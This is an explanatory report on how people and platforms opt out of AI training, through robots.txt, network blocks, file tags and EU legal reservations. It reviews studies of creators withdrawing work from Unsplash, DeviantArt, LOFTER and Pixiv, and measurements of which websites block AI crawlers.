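# How Opt-Outs Prompted by AI Outputs Change the Data That Later Models Learn From

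## How training data are collected and how people can refuse

Large language models and image generators learn from material that people made for other reasons, such as news articles, forum answers, drawings, product pages and computer code. Developers gather this material, much of it from the public web, into a training corpus, the collection on which a model trains. An illustrator may later find that an image generator produces passable versions of her style, and a newspaper may find that a chatbot answers the questions that used to bring readers to its site. Some people and organizations whose work was collected respond with an opt-out, meaning any act by which they refuse to let their material be used for AI training. Because developers keep training new models on newly collected data, opt-outs made in response to one model can change what a later one learns.

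### From web page to training corpus

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Large AI companies run their own crawlers. OpenAI, for example, collects training data with GPTBot. Many developers instead start with the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 to give researchers the kind of web data that only large search companies then had. Its crawler, CCBot, typically copies more than two billion pages about once a month, and anyone can download the results for free.

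The archive covers only part of the web, and covers it unevenly. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, explains that the crawl favours domains that many other sites link to and heavily over-represents English. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. More than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. Most developers used one of a few versions that others had already filtered, such as Google's C4. A site that refuses CCBot will therefore be missing from the data that many developers draw on in future. How far this applies to the leading commercial models is less clear, because several companies had stopped describing their training data by 2023.

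Developers filter archived web pages in many steps before training a model on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for this process. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, which ran through the end of 2024. They extracted the text, then removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion, about one in twenty-six of the original documents. A classifier then sorted these by topic and quality, and the developers drew on them for their final mix. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in that mix. The rest included computer code and academic PDFs,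 which the institute collected with its own crawler.

So most of what a crawler copies is never used to train a model, for reasons unrelated to consent. Removing duplicates also makes some refusals less effective. If ten sites carry the same article and the developer keeps one copy, the corpus will still contain the text even if nine of the sites withdraw.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its curators searched Common Crawl for the address of each image file and the short description attached to it in the page's code. They published only these addresses and descriptions, so everyone who uses the set must download the images themselves. If an artist takes a picture down, it will be missing from later downloads, even of an old dataset. But a refusal posted on her own website may go unnoticed,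 because the image address often points to a hosting service and the dataset does not record the page on which the image appeared.

### Stock and flow

Training data can be divided into a stock of material that developers or archives have already collected and a flow of new material that becomes available over time. Refusal has a limited effect on the stock, because a site that blocks a crawler today stops future visits but does not remove earlier copies. Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as "immutable once written".

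Developers routinely combine existing datasets with newer crawls. For its Portuguese models, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used ready-made datasets built from earlier crawls and processed only the Common Crawl releases that had appeared since, mainly those of 2025, to avoid repeating work. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) similarly trained its Turkish model on an existing collection plus data from the recent months it did not cover. A site that began blocking CCBot in January 2025 could still be present in the older part of either corpus. It could withhold only what it published afterwards, which is the material a model needs to learn about recent events.

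A developer can apply a website's opt-out to data collected before it was made. For the Swiss open model described in *Apertus* (2025), the developers checked which websites were blocking well-known AI crawlers and removed those sites from every earlier crawl in their data, back to 2013. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept this rule for the successor in *Apertus 1.5*. But Apertus 1.5 continued training from the finished 1.0 models, so when a site opted out between the two versions, removing it from the new data did not undo what the earlier models had already learned from it.

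### Training and retrieval

A web page can shape a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. In training, developers use the page's text to adjust the model's numerical settings, long before anyone asks a question. In retrieval, the system fetches the page when a user asks a question and passes its text to the model along with the question.

OpenAI uses separate programs to visit websites, and a site can set different rules for each. GPTBot collects pages for training. OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search features, which take about a day to reflect a change in a site's preferences. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request calls for it, and OpenAI warns that a site's crawler rules may not apply because a person started the visit. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot can therefore still find its articles summarised in ChatGPT. If it blocks only OAI-SearchBot, it may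 lose visibility in search while its articles remain available for training. People reacting to a chatbot's output do not always know which program collected the material, and may block the wrong one.

For this reason, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, wants to let publishers state preferences about the purposes their material is used for, rather than about the tools. Agreement on the purposes has been slow. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the IETF's working group has nearly settled definitions of "AI training" and "search", but that the use of pages when an AI system answers a question is still disputed.

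### The ways to refuse

The most familiar opt-out is an entry in robots.txt, a public file in which a website's operator lists what crawlers may fetch. The lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the entire site, and replacing `GPTBot` with `CCBot` addresses Common Crawl instead. Compliance is voluntary, though both organisations offer the file as a way to control their crawlers. Operators must list each crawler separately, but Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* of October 2026 would let them use a single training opt-out token. A site that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot stays in the Common Crawl archive. The Apertus team checked for blocks on other crawlers, but developers who don't check can still use the site's archived pages.

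The file is also under the site operator's control, so an illustrator who posts her drawings on a social platform cannot change that platform's robots.txt. In a position paper for a 2024 IETF workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites that carry their work.

In network-level blocking, the site's operator, or a company such as Cloudflare that delivers the site's pages to visitors, refuses the crawler's connection. This works even on a crawler that ignores robots.txt, provided the network recognises it. But as Lawenda notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), such a block leaves no trace in the site's public files. A developer who cleans an old archive by reading robots.txt will therefore miss the block and keep the older copies of the site's pages.

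Other signals attach to a page or a file. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, lists markers that can go in a page's code, in the information a server sends with the page, or inside an image file. The art platform DeviantArt introduced one of them, the `noai` tag, in 2022. Unlike a robots.txt rule, a marker inside an image file can stay with the picture when someone reposts it, but it has no effect unless the dataset's builder checks for it. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, are lines in robots.txt that specify permitted and refused uses without naming crawlers. The line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` allows search engines and refuses training by anyone.

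A site's terms of service can also prohibit scraping or AI training. These terms may support a lawsuit, but they are written in ordinary prose, which crawlers do not normally interpret. A developer who wants to honour them needs a person or program to read each site's terms.

Account settings instead cover conversations with a chatbot, or posts that a platform holds and might use or sell. A setting applies only to the company that offers it, so it does not affect public posts that an outside crawler has copied. The company's terms determine whether the setting affects data already collected.

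Deleting a post or page keeps it out of later crawls but doesn't remove copies that have already been archived or reposted. To have those removed, an owner has to approach whoever holds them. Baack reports that the *New York Times* pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archive. Ceasing to publish needs no cooperation from any developer, but it affects only future collection and leaves no signal that a developer could count or respect.

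### The European right to refuse

Some ways of refusing have legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including commercial developers, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4(3) removes that permission where rightholders have expressly reserved this use in an appropriate way, which for works online can mean a "machine-readable" notice. Under Article 53(1)(c) of the 2024 AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. Signatories to a voluntary Code of Practice also commit to following the machine-readable preferences that sites express, although signing it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

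The law is unsettled on what counts as an appropriate reservation. According to Lawenda, German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, while the text of the Slovak law requires no particular form. The District Court of Amsterdam found in 2024 that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court called it disputed whether a statement in ordinary language can be machine-readable, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not decided the further appeal by October 2026. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproduction at all, and whether Article 4 applies to it. The right to reserve belongs to the rightholder, but the site's operator or hosting company usually writes the file that crawlers read.

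### The feedback loop

Opt-outs that respond to AI outputs can form a loop with five steps:

1. A developer trains a model on the available corpus and releases it.
2. People whose material could serve as training data see its outputs, or feel their effects on income, readership or reputation.
3. Some of them withdraw material or stop supplying it.
4. The next corpus changes, provided that developers honour the refusals or cannot get round them, and that the stock and copies elsewhere do not fill the gap.
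5. The next model differs from the one it would otherwise have been, and its outputs meet the public in turn.

A corpus can shrink without becoming distorted. For example, a corpus might draw on a hundred equally large sites, ten of them medical journals. If half the sites of every kind leave, journals still make up 10% of what remains. If five journals leave and every other site stays, their share falls to about 5%. The second case is a selection effect, in which the remaining data differ from the full pool because those who withdraw differ from those who stay.

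The loop also depends on why people opt out. A strategic opt-out is a response to what models do with the material, made to improve the refuser's own position. For example, a publisher may block crawlers to keep its readers or obtain a licence fee, and an artist may do so to make imitation harder. An opt-out is strategic only if the person would have left the material available had the models behaved differently. A shop whose hosting company adds a blocking line to every customer's robots.txt has made no such decision. Someone who switches off data sharing so that a company will not keep their medical questions may do so regardless of how good the model's answers are. People can have mixed motives, which are rarely clear from the record of a block or a deletion.

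AI outputs can cause people to lose interest in posting, which is hard to classify as an opt-out. For example, a regular on a programming forum may start taking questions to a chatbot and stop writing answers for others. This leaves less text for later models to learn from, as a boycott would, but the person has not refused anything. Paying the forum's owner a licence fee or improving opt-out signals would not by itself give that person a reason to return.

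## How artists and photographers respond when AI uses their work

Artists post less for many reasons, so a fall in uploads after an AI tool appears does not show that the tool caused the fall. To isolate the effect of AI, economists have used natural experiments, in which an event affects some creators much more than other, similar ones. Four such studies cover the photo site Unsplash and the art platforms DeviantArt, LOFTER and Pixiv. On all four, the creators most exposed to AI cut their uploads, but the events differed. Unsplash contributors learned that their work was available for training AI, artists on LOFTER and Pixiv faced a new image generator, and on DeviantArt both happened on the same day.

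### The Unsplash dataset

Unsplash is a stock-photo site whose contributors let anyone use most of their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a dataset covering 25,000 nature photos, which anyone could use, including companies training AI. The dataset contained keywords and other information about each picture and made the pictures easy to download. Contributors were not paid and could not opt out, although they could delete their pictures or accounts. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024; expanded in 2025) examines how contributors reacted.

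Unsplash picked the photos with a database query for 25,000 pictures that its editors had featured and that image-recognition software had confidently labelled "nature". The query set no order, so the database returned whichever eligible pictures it found first. This put 8,298 contributors in the dataset and left out 3,754 others who also had eligible pictures. Because chance played a large part in the selection, the people left out make a useful comparison group. However, they uploaded only about one picture a month before the release, while the included contributors uploaded about three and had larger collections, which gave them more chances of selection.

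Both groups also appeared in a second dataset that covered the whole site. Unsplash offered this dataset only for non-commercial research and reviewed each application by hand. The study therefore measures the extra effect of open, commercial access.

The researchers compared how much uploads changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra fall among included contributors is the effect of the dataset. Uploads in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 months before the release. Afterwards, included contributors uploaded about 1.1 fewer pictures a month than expected, or 38% of their earlier average of 2.9. The share of them who uploaded anything in a given month fell by 7 percentage points, from 26%.

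The 38% figure depends on counting the change in pictures rather than in percentages. If uploads had halved in both groups, from 3 to 1.5 a month for included contributors and from 1 to 0.5 for the others, the included contributors would have lost one more picture a month even though the dataset had no effect. Peukert and colleagues also tried a Poisson model, which compares proportional changes. It showed no significant fall across all contributors, but a fall of about 16% after excluding the most prolific 5%, and 18% after excluding the top 10%. They prefer their original method, partly because a few very active people can sway the Poisson result. Ordinary contributors seem to have reacted, but the average size of the reaction is uncertain.

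Contributors with one picture in the dataset cut their uploads by 22%, and those with several by 45%. The researchers take this as a sign that people knew their pictures were included, which Unsplash had announced on its blog and in its newsletter. However, contributors with several pictures had been uploading more than three times as much as those with one, so the problem of counting pictures rather than percentages applies here too.

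Professionals reacted more strongly. The estimated loss was 1.2 pictures a month for people with professional equipment and 0.7 for people without it. Among people who advertised themselves as available for hire, it was 1.6. Many professional photographers who discussed the release in online forums complained that Unsplash was devaluing their work and giving it away. The stronger reaction fits a strategic response, since people who make a living from photography have more to lose if AI replaces stock pictures.

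The effect also grew over time, from 34% before August 2022 to 49% afterwards. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers, was released to the public that month. Contributors had begun to hold back before convincing AI images were widely available, and held back more once they were. The later increase may partly reflect the site's launch of Unsplash+ in October 2022, which pays contributors and forbids the use of their pictures for AI. Included contributors were three times as likely as the comparison group to join, and some may have saved new work for it.

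### Fewer new pictures, but few deletions

For 1,084 contributors, the researchers also counted Instagram posts. Those in the dataset posted less on Unsplash, which had released it, but no less on Instagram. The sample leans towards less active Instagram users, because the researchers could see only the latest 20 posts from each account. Even so, a general loss of interest in photography is unlikely to explain the drop on Unsplash. Posting less there did not necessarily keep the photographers' pictures away from AI, since artists later learned that Instagram's owner, Meta, might train its models on their posts.

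Few contributors removed what they had already uploaded. By May 2023, about 4.5% of those in the dataset had no pictures left on Unsplash, compared with 3.8% of the comparison group. (The text of the 2024 version reverses these rates, but its table is clear.) For individual pictures, the difference ran the other way, with about 7% of the treated pictures gone, against 9% of the others. The release therefore reduced new uploads far more than it reduced the existing stock.

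Peukert and colleagues estimate that the release cut the growth of the whole collection by about 2%, because only 4% of contributors were in the dataset. They calculate that opening the entire collection to commercial AI would have cut growth by 39%, although their introduction says "half". They get 39% by assuming that everyone would react as strongly as the included contributors, who were unusually active and had caught the editors' attention.

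The totals in this calculation are also hard to reconcile with the main result. The calculation puts the loss from the actual release at 19,313 pictures over three years, but if 8,298 people each uploaded 1.1 fewer pictures a month, the loss over that period would be roughly 300,000. The figures differ because the calculation assumes the included contributors uploaded no more than the average member. The study gives good reason to expect a larger loss from a larger release, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of that loss.

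### Who kept contributing

The pictures that people went on uploading were also less varied. To measure this, the researchers compared the keywords of each new picture with those of pictures uploaded before June 2019. They turned the keywords into lists of numbers, arranged so that pictures with related keywords had similar lists. They then calculated two things:

- **Variety** is low when a new picture is, on average, similar to the older ones.
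- **Novelty** is low when a new picture has many near-matches among the older ones.

The average similarity of included contributors' uploads rose by 5% relative to the comparison group after the release. The number of near-matches rose by 14% or 29%, depending on how close a match had to be to count.

The collection could have become narrower because photographers started to take more conventional pictures, or because those with more distinctive work cut back most on uploading. For example, if one member of a site photographs beaches and another photographs lichen, the collection becomes narrower when the second stops uploading, even though neither has changed style.

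To separate these explanations, Peukert and colleagues compared each person's uploads with that person's earlier ones. In this comparison, the rise in average similarity shrank from 5% to less than 2%, and the rise in near-matches was no longer statistically significant. So the collection changed mainly because of who kept contributing, and how much, rather than because individuals changed what they photographed. The photographers who remained could not have corrected this selection effect just by working as they always had.

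Keywords are a crude measure, since two photos labelled "mountain" and "snow" can look nothing alike. But uploads of pictures that Unsplash's editors later featured fell by 60%, much more than uploads in general, which is another sign that the site lost some of its better material.

### DeviantArt's image generator

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt, one of the largest online art platforms, launched an image generator called DreamUp and made its members' art available for AI training unless they opted out. After two days of protest, DeviantArt reversed the default. Many artists were still angry, and some closed their accounts or stopped posting.

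In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of handmade objects such as jewellery and dolls. None of the artists had labelled any of their work as AI-made. Digital artists had more to fear from an image generator because it can produce a passable digital painting but not a physical necklace. After the generator's launch, digital artists posted 21% fewer works relative to craft artists.

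That estimate comes from a Poisson model. The method behind the 38% figure for Unsplash gives a 12% fall here, which is not statistically significant. Further checks give falls of 10% to 19%. The true effect could be larger, because some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data. As with the Unsplash photographers, the artists who also used Instagram did not post significantly less there.

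Instagram likes also helped show whether artists were keeping their best work off DeviantArt. Works posted on both platforms tended to get more likes on Instagram than works posted only on Instagram. This gap did not change after DreamUp's launch, so each artist seems to have held back good and weak pieces alike. More and less successful artists also cut their output by similar amounts.

This is compatible with the Unsplash results, because a platform can keep its share of popular work while losing unusual subjects. Lin measured quality by popularity, while Peukert and colleagues measured how much new pictures differed from old ones.

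Other artists on DeviantArt took up AI. About 11% of artists in the sample labelled at least one work as AI-made, and their output rose by 55% to 60% relative to that of craft artists. The alternative method gives a rise of just under 40%, which is not statistically significant. Newcomers who used AI and joined in August 2023 posted far more, at about 1,500 works a month each in their first three months, but newcomers' works received fewer downloads than those of established artists.

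These opposite reactions can change the makeup of an art collection while barely changing its size. Before DreamUp, the digital artists in the study who did not use AI together posted about 6,300 works a month, and those who later adopted it posted about 2,800. A 21% fall in the first group and a 55% rise in the second would leave the total almost the same, but the adopters' share would grow from 31% to 47%, before counting newcomers. A developer who collected art from DeviantArt in 2023 and checked only the number of works could easily miss the change.

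### LOFTER's two-day experiment

The Chinese creative platform LOFTER launched its own image generator on 6 March 2023. Unlike DeviantArt, it told artists that it had not used their work for training, but the protests were still fierce. According to *Platform AI Policies*, the online appendix to a study by three researchers at New York University, LOFTER restricted the tool the next day, took it offline by 8 March and then apologised twice.

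In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) found that artists on LOFTER posted less after the launch of a generative AI tool there. Because the tool affected everyone on LOFTER at once, they compared artists at the same stage of membership. For example, they compared artists who had been members for a year in March 2023 with artists who had joined three to seven months earlier, using the earlier group's uploads from when they too had been members for a year.

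The estimated size of the fall depends on the statistical model. The Poisson model in *Platform AI Policies* implies a fall of 23% in the first month and about 45% in each of the next two. A Marketing Science Institute (MSI) summary of a talk by Fu gives a more conservative estimate of "more than 15%". Uploads were still lower than expected after six months, long after the tool was gone.

Another event in March 2023 could have discouraged Chinese artists generally, but uploads rose slightly over the same period on Graffiti Kingdom, a rival platform that had banned AI-made art in February. Huang, Fu and Ghose conclude that artists responded more to what each policy implied about the platform's commitment to human work than to the tool or the ban itself. *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), NYU Stern's summary of the research, draws the lesson that the way a platform introduces AI can affect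 whether contributors stay.

The artists who cut back most on LOFTER were popular ones, those who also posted on other platforms and those who disliked AI. In their posts, they complained mainly that AI would replace artists, made poor pictures and infringed copyright. The copyright complaint suggests that some artists did not believe LOFTER's assurance about training, or objected to how other people's work had been used. So a platform can cause artists to withdraw without using their art, but the LOFTER study cannot rule out worries about training as a contributing cause.

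### Seeing AI images or learning about training

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime-style art, provides a cleaner test of how artists respond to AI images because it had neither launched a generator nor released its members' work. In October 2022, an outside company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, AI produced about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, where characters have to look the same from one panel to the next.

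In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared illustrators with comic artists, excluding those who used AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was larger among people who drew characters from series popular with AI users, such as Pokémon. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which matter to artists who hope to turn viewers into paying subscribers.

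Competition for attention therefore explains part of the fall on Pixiv, and that part is not necessarily an opt-out. On DeviantArt, by contrast, Lin found no clear drop in views or downloads per work. In slides also titled *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2025) attributes the withdrawal there to anger or fear of future competition.

Some Pixiv illustrators also changed their subjects, which few Unsplash photographers appear to have done. The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI used tags common on AI images less often and drew characters from a wider range of series. Selection is therefore not the only way human work can change, especially where artists can see which subjects are flooded with AI images.

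The four events separate the two possible causes to different degrees:

| Platform | What the platform did with creators' work | Were AI images widely available? | Estimated fall in uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | Released it for commercial AI training, with no opt-out | Not until 2022 | 38% (34% before August 2022, 49% after) |
| DeviantArt | Made it available for training by default for two days | Yes | 21% |
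| LOFTER | Said that it had not used it | Yes | 23% to 45% |
| Pixiv | Took no new action | Yes | 10% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and samples. On Pixiv, the most productive 1% of creators reacted more strongly than others, and Kim and colleagues argue that studies of successful artists may therefore overstate the average effect. The main Unsplash and DeviantArt samples consist of people whose work each site's editors had featured.

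Unsplash offers the best evidence that people react to the use of their work, because the decline there began about two years before good image generators became public. Its contributors had already allowed free commercial use, so the prospect of AI training seems to have bothered them in a way other free uses had not.

The fall on DeviantArt is harder to interpret. Lin attributes it to copyright concerns and notes that most artists there did not object to earlier generators such as Midjourney. They protested when they learned that their own art was in the training data by default. But the same default applied to craft artists, and comparing them with digital artists cancels out any reaction the two groups shared. The 21% therefore mostly reflects the greater threat that digital artists faced from imitation and competition.

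None of the studies can show whether an artist had seen a convincing imitation of their work. Upload counts also don't show whether artists who keep posting protect their images with tools such as Glaze or Nightshade. Glaze makes small changes to an image that hinder a model from copying the artist's style, while Nightshade makes changes that can damage a model trained on the image.

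## Which websites block AI crawlers, and who makes the decision

Artists on DeviantArt or Pixiv can decide what to upload, but only the site's operator can ask crawlers to stay away from the whole site. Operators make this request in a robots.txt file, and researchers can count the requests because the files are public and archives hold old copies. The published share of websites making the request ranges from under 1% to almost 80%, mainly because the counts cover very different groups of sites. The files don't show who made the decision. On many small sites, a hosting company or shop platform added the request, and the owner may not know it is there.

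### Growth since 2023

OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler on 7 August 2023 and explained how to block it. Some news sites blocked it within weeks. *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?* (2024), a Reuters Institute factsheet by Richard Fletcher, covers the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of them blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked most often (57%), followed by broadcasters (48%) and outlets that had started online (31%).

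In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 websites, not just news sites, whose text appears in widely used training corpora. They found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024. Lawenda, citing their figures, reports that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains. A small share of websites can therefore account for a much larger share of the text that developers could lose.

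Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, tracked reputable news sites for longer, using Internet Archive copies of their robots.txt files. The share that fully disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share blocking GPTBot was 53% in May 2024 and barely changed after that. Over the following year, the share blocking Anthropic's ClaudeBot rose from 7% to 42%, and the share blocking Common Crawl's CCBot rose from 41% to 48%. Most of the growth in that period came from sites that already blocked some AI crawlers and added others to their robots.txt files.

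The share of the largest news sites that block AI crawlers has continued to rise. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one of six training crawlers. A similar count in February 2024 found that 61 of 106 sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler. Some publishers have also switched from blocking named crawlers to blocking all AI bots except those they have approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and *Time* now do this.

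### Why published rates differ so much

Large news organisations have valuable text and staff who follow what AI companies do. Few other websites have either, so blocking rates among top news sites are a poor guide to the web as a whole. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot. Among the top thousand, the share was 25.2%. It also varied by subject, from more than 14% of news and entertainment sites to 4% of shopping sites.

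Companies that want customers to find them have less reason to block AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies and found that 3.2% blocked a training crawler. Ninety-eight of the files named GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it. Operators also name crawlers in order to allow them, so counting the sites that mention an AI crawler would greatly overstate how many block one.

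The lowest opt-out rates come from counts of entire national webs. In October 2026, Lawenda checked every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in recent Common Crawl releases, plus some other Polish domains. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 had opted out, or about 1.3%. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites in these countries opted out far more often, including 31% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular.

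The figures also depend on what researchers count as a refusal:

| Sites | Date | Refusal counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 top British and American news sites | January 2026 | At least one of six training crawlers | 79% | Tobitt |
| 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | At least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
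| 3,668 news outlets of all kinds | 2025 | GPTBot | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| The million most visited sites | 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 startups | October 2026 | At least one of seven training crawlers | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% | Lawenda |

A site that blocks one AI crawler may still allow the rest. In the IPTC's running count of about 500 news publishers, 49% block at least one AI crawler, but no more than 41% block any single one. Small sites are less thorough. Among the sites that Lawenda found using crawler rules to opt out, 20% to 42% named only one company's crawlers, depending on the country, and only 18% to 53% blocked CCBot.

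Other sites refuse all crawlers, often for reasons that predate generative AI. About 4% of the top million block even Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine. Some of the 10.6% that block GPTBot may therefore have no particular objection to AI. Lawenda left out sites that refuse every crawler. Including them would have raised the national rates to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

### Reputable news sites and misinformation sites

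If unreliable sites block AI crawlers less often than reliable ones, opt-outs could lower the quality of the text that remains. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this difference using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets on accuracy and political leaning. They compared 3,369 outlets rated accurate and credible with 710 rated unreliable, which they call misinformation sites. They found that 60.0% of the credible outlets fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

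Both percentages (1,908 of 3,179 sites and 45 of 493) leave out sites without a valid robots.txt file. But crawlers may treat a missing file as permission, and more than a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file. If every working site is counted, the shares fall to 58% and 7%, and the gap between them hardly changes.

The share of reputable sites that refuse AI crawlers rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites that do so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%, widening the gap in percentage points. Reputable sites named 15.5 crawlers in their files on average, compared with fewer than one for misinformation sites. The three strictest sites, which each refused 54 crawlers, all belong to the American newspaper group WEHCO Media, so one company's policy can count as several refusals.

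Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap for GPTBot alone. Among outlets with high accuracy ratings, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. They used the same ratings organisation, so their result confirms the difference in blocking but not the organisation's judgement of which sites are reliable.

Popularity does not fully explain the difference. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 14 misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites and found that 10 placed no limits on AI crawlers in robots.txt. They did not test whether the sites' size or sources of income mattered. A newspaper that sells subscriptions could lose subscribers when a chatbot summarises its articles for free, while people who run a site mainly to spread a message may welcome another way to reach readers.

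The gap nearly disappears in another test, in which the researchers requested each site's home page under an ordinary name and again under the name ClaudeBot. ClaudeBot was turned away by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. With Anthropic-AI, another crawler name, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the reputable sites that turned away both crawler names, nearly half had also refused both in robots.txt, but only one misinformation site had done so.

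Misinformation sites are therefore less open to Anthropic's crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. On many of these sites, a security service may be blocking bots without the owner having considered AI training. Filtering previously collected data by robots.txt would therefore remove many reputable sites but keep most of the misinformation. The effect on the overall mix of text also depends on how much each group originally supplied.

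### Opt-outs that platforms set for their customers

Most website owners do not write their own robots.txt file. The company that hosts the site or provides its shop software often generates it, sometimes for thousands of customers at once. Lawenda uses the term delegated consent for an opt-out signal that such a company sets on its customers' behalf.

To find out who had set each signal, Lawenda compared the files with the standard templates of known companies and looked for identical copies on different sites. Default settings, which apply unless the customer changes them, produced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% of those in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

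The Czech and Slovak figures come almost entirely from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default setting allows search engines to use a shop's pages but refuses AI training. In a sample of 25 shops, 23 gained the line for this setting in robots.txt between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all its shops at once. Without the Shoptet template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Someone who tracked only the national rate would have seen a sudden rise in refusals, without knowing that it came from one company's decision rather than from thousands of shopkeepers.

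Few site owners change the default setting, whether it refuses or allows AI crawlers. About 60% to 67% of Shoptet shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary have the default opt-out, as do 95% of Polish shops on IdoSell, which also opts shops out by default. By contrast, only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites use the platform's optional setting against AI crawlers. Between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites Cloudflare serves in the five countries use its ready-made robots.txt file, which refuses AI training.

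The gap between 2% and 60% is probably somewhat overstated. Cloudflare's ready-made file also blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so sites that use the file tend to be missing from the Common Crawl lists used to calculate these percentages. But including those sites would be unlikely to close the gap.

Many opt-outs are therefore not a site owner's reaction to anything a model produced. Shoptet may have been reacting to AI when it chose its default, and some of its customers no doubt agree with the choice, but that one decision appears in the data as thousands of separate refusals. A new default could change the number of refusals within weeks, even if paying the shopkeepers or improving the models had no effect.

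Some of the remaining opt-outs are not personal decisions either. Lawenda classed 42% of Polish opt-outs, 51% of Hungarian ones and 58% of German ones as individual files, meaning that they matched no template or other site's file. On closer inspection, about 43% of such files appeared to come from software. Only 0.23% to 0.44% of all sites had an opt-out file that differed from templates and other sites' files in more than trivial details, such as blank lines or the site's own name.

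Defaults may soon matter more. Cloudflare (2025) reported in September 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains used its ready-made file, which their owners had to switch on. Cloudflare then announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026 new customers' sites would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. In August, Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that domains funded by advertising now refused training by default. Counts of opt-outs could therefore rise sharply without any change in how owners feel about AI.

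### What lists based on Common Crawl miss

A list of domains drawn from Common Crawl leaves out many of the sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, so it underestimates the rate of blocking.

Lawenda measured the error in Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes a complete list. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded and 4.30% of those had opted out. The rate was 2.94% among sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among the rest. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot.

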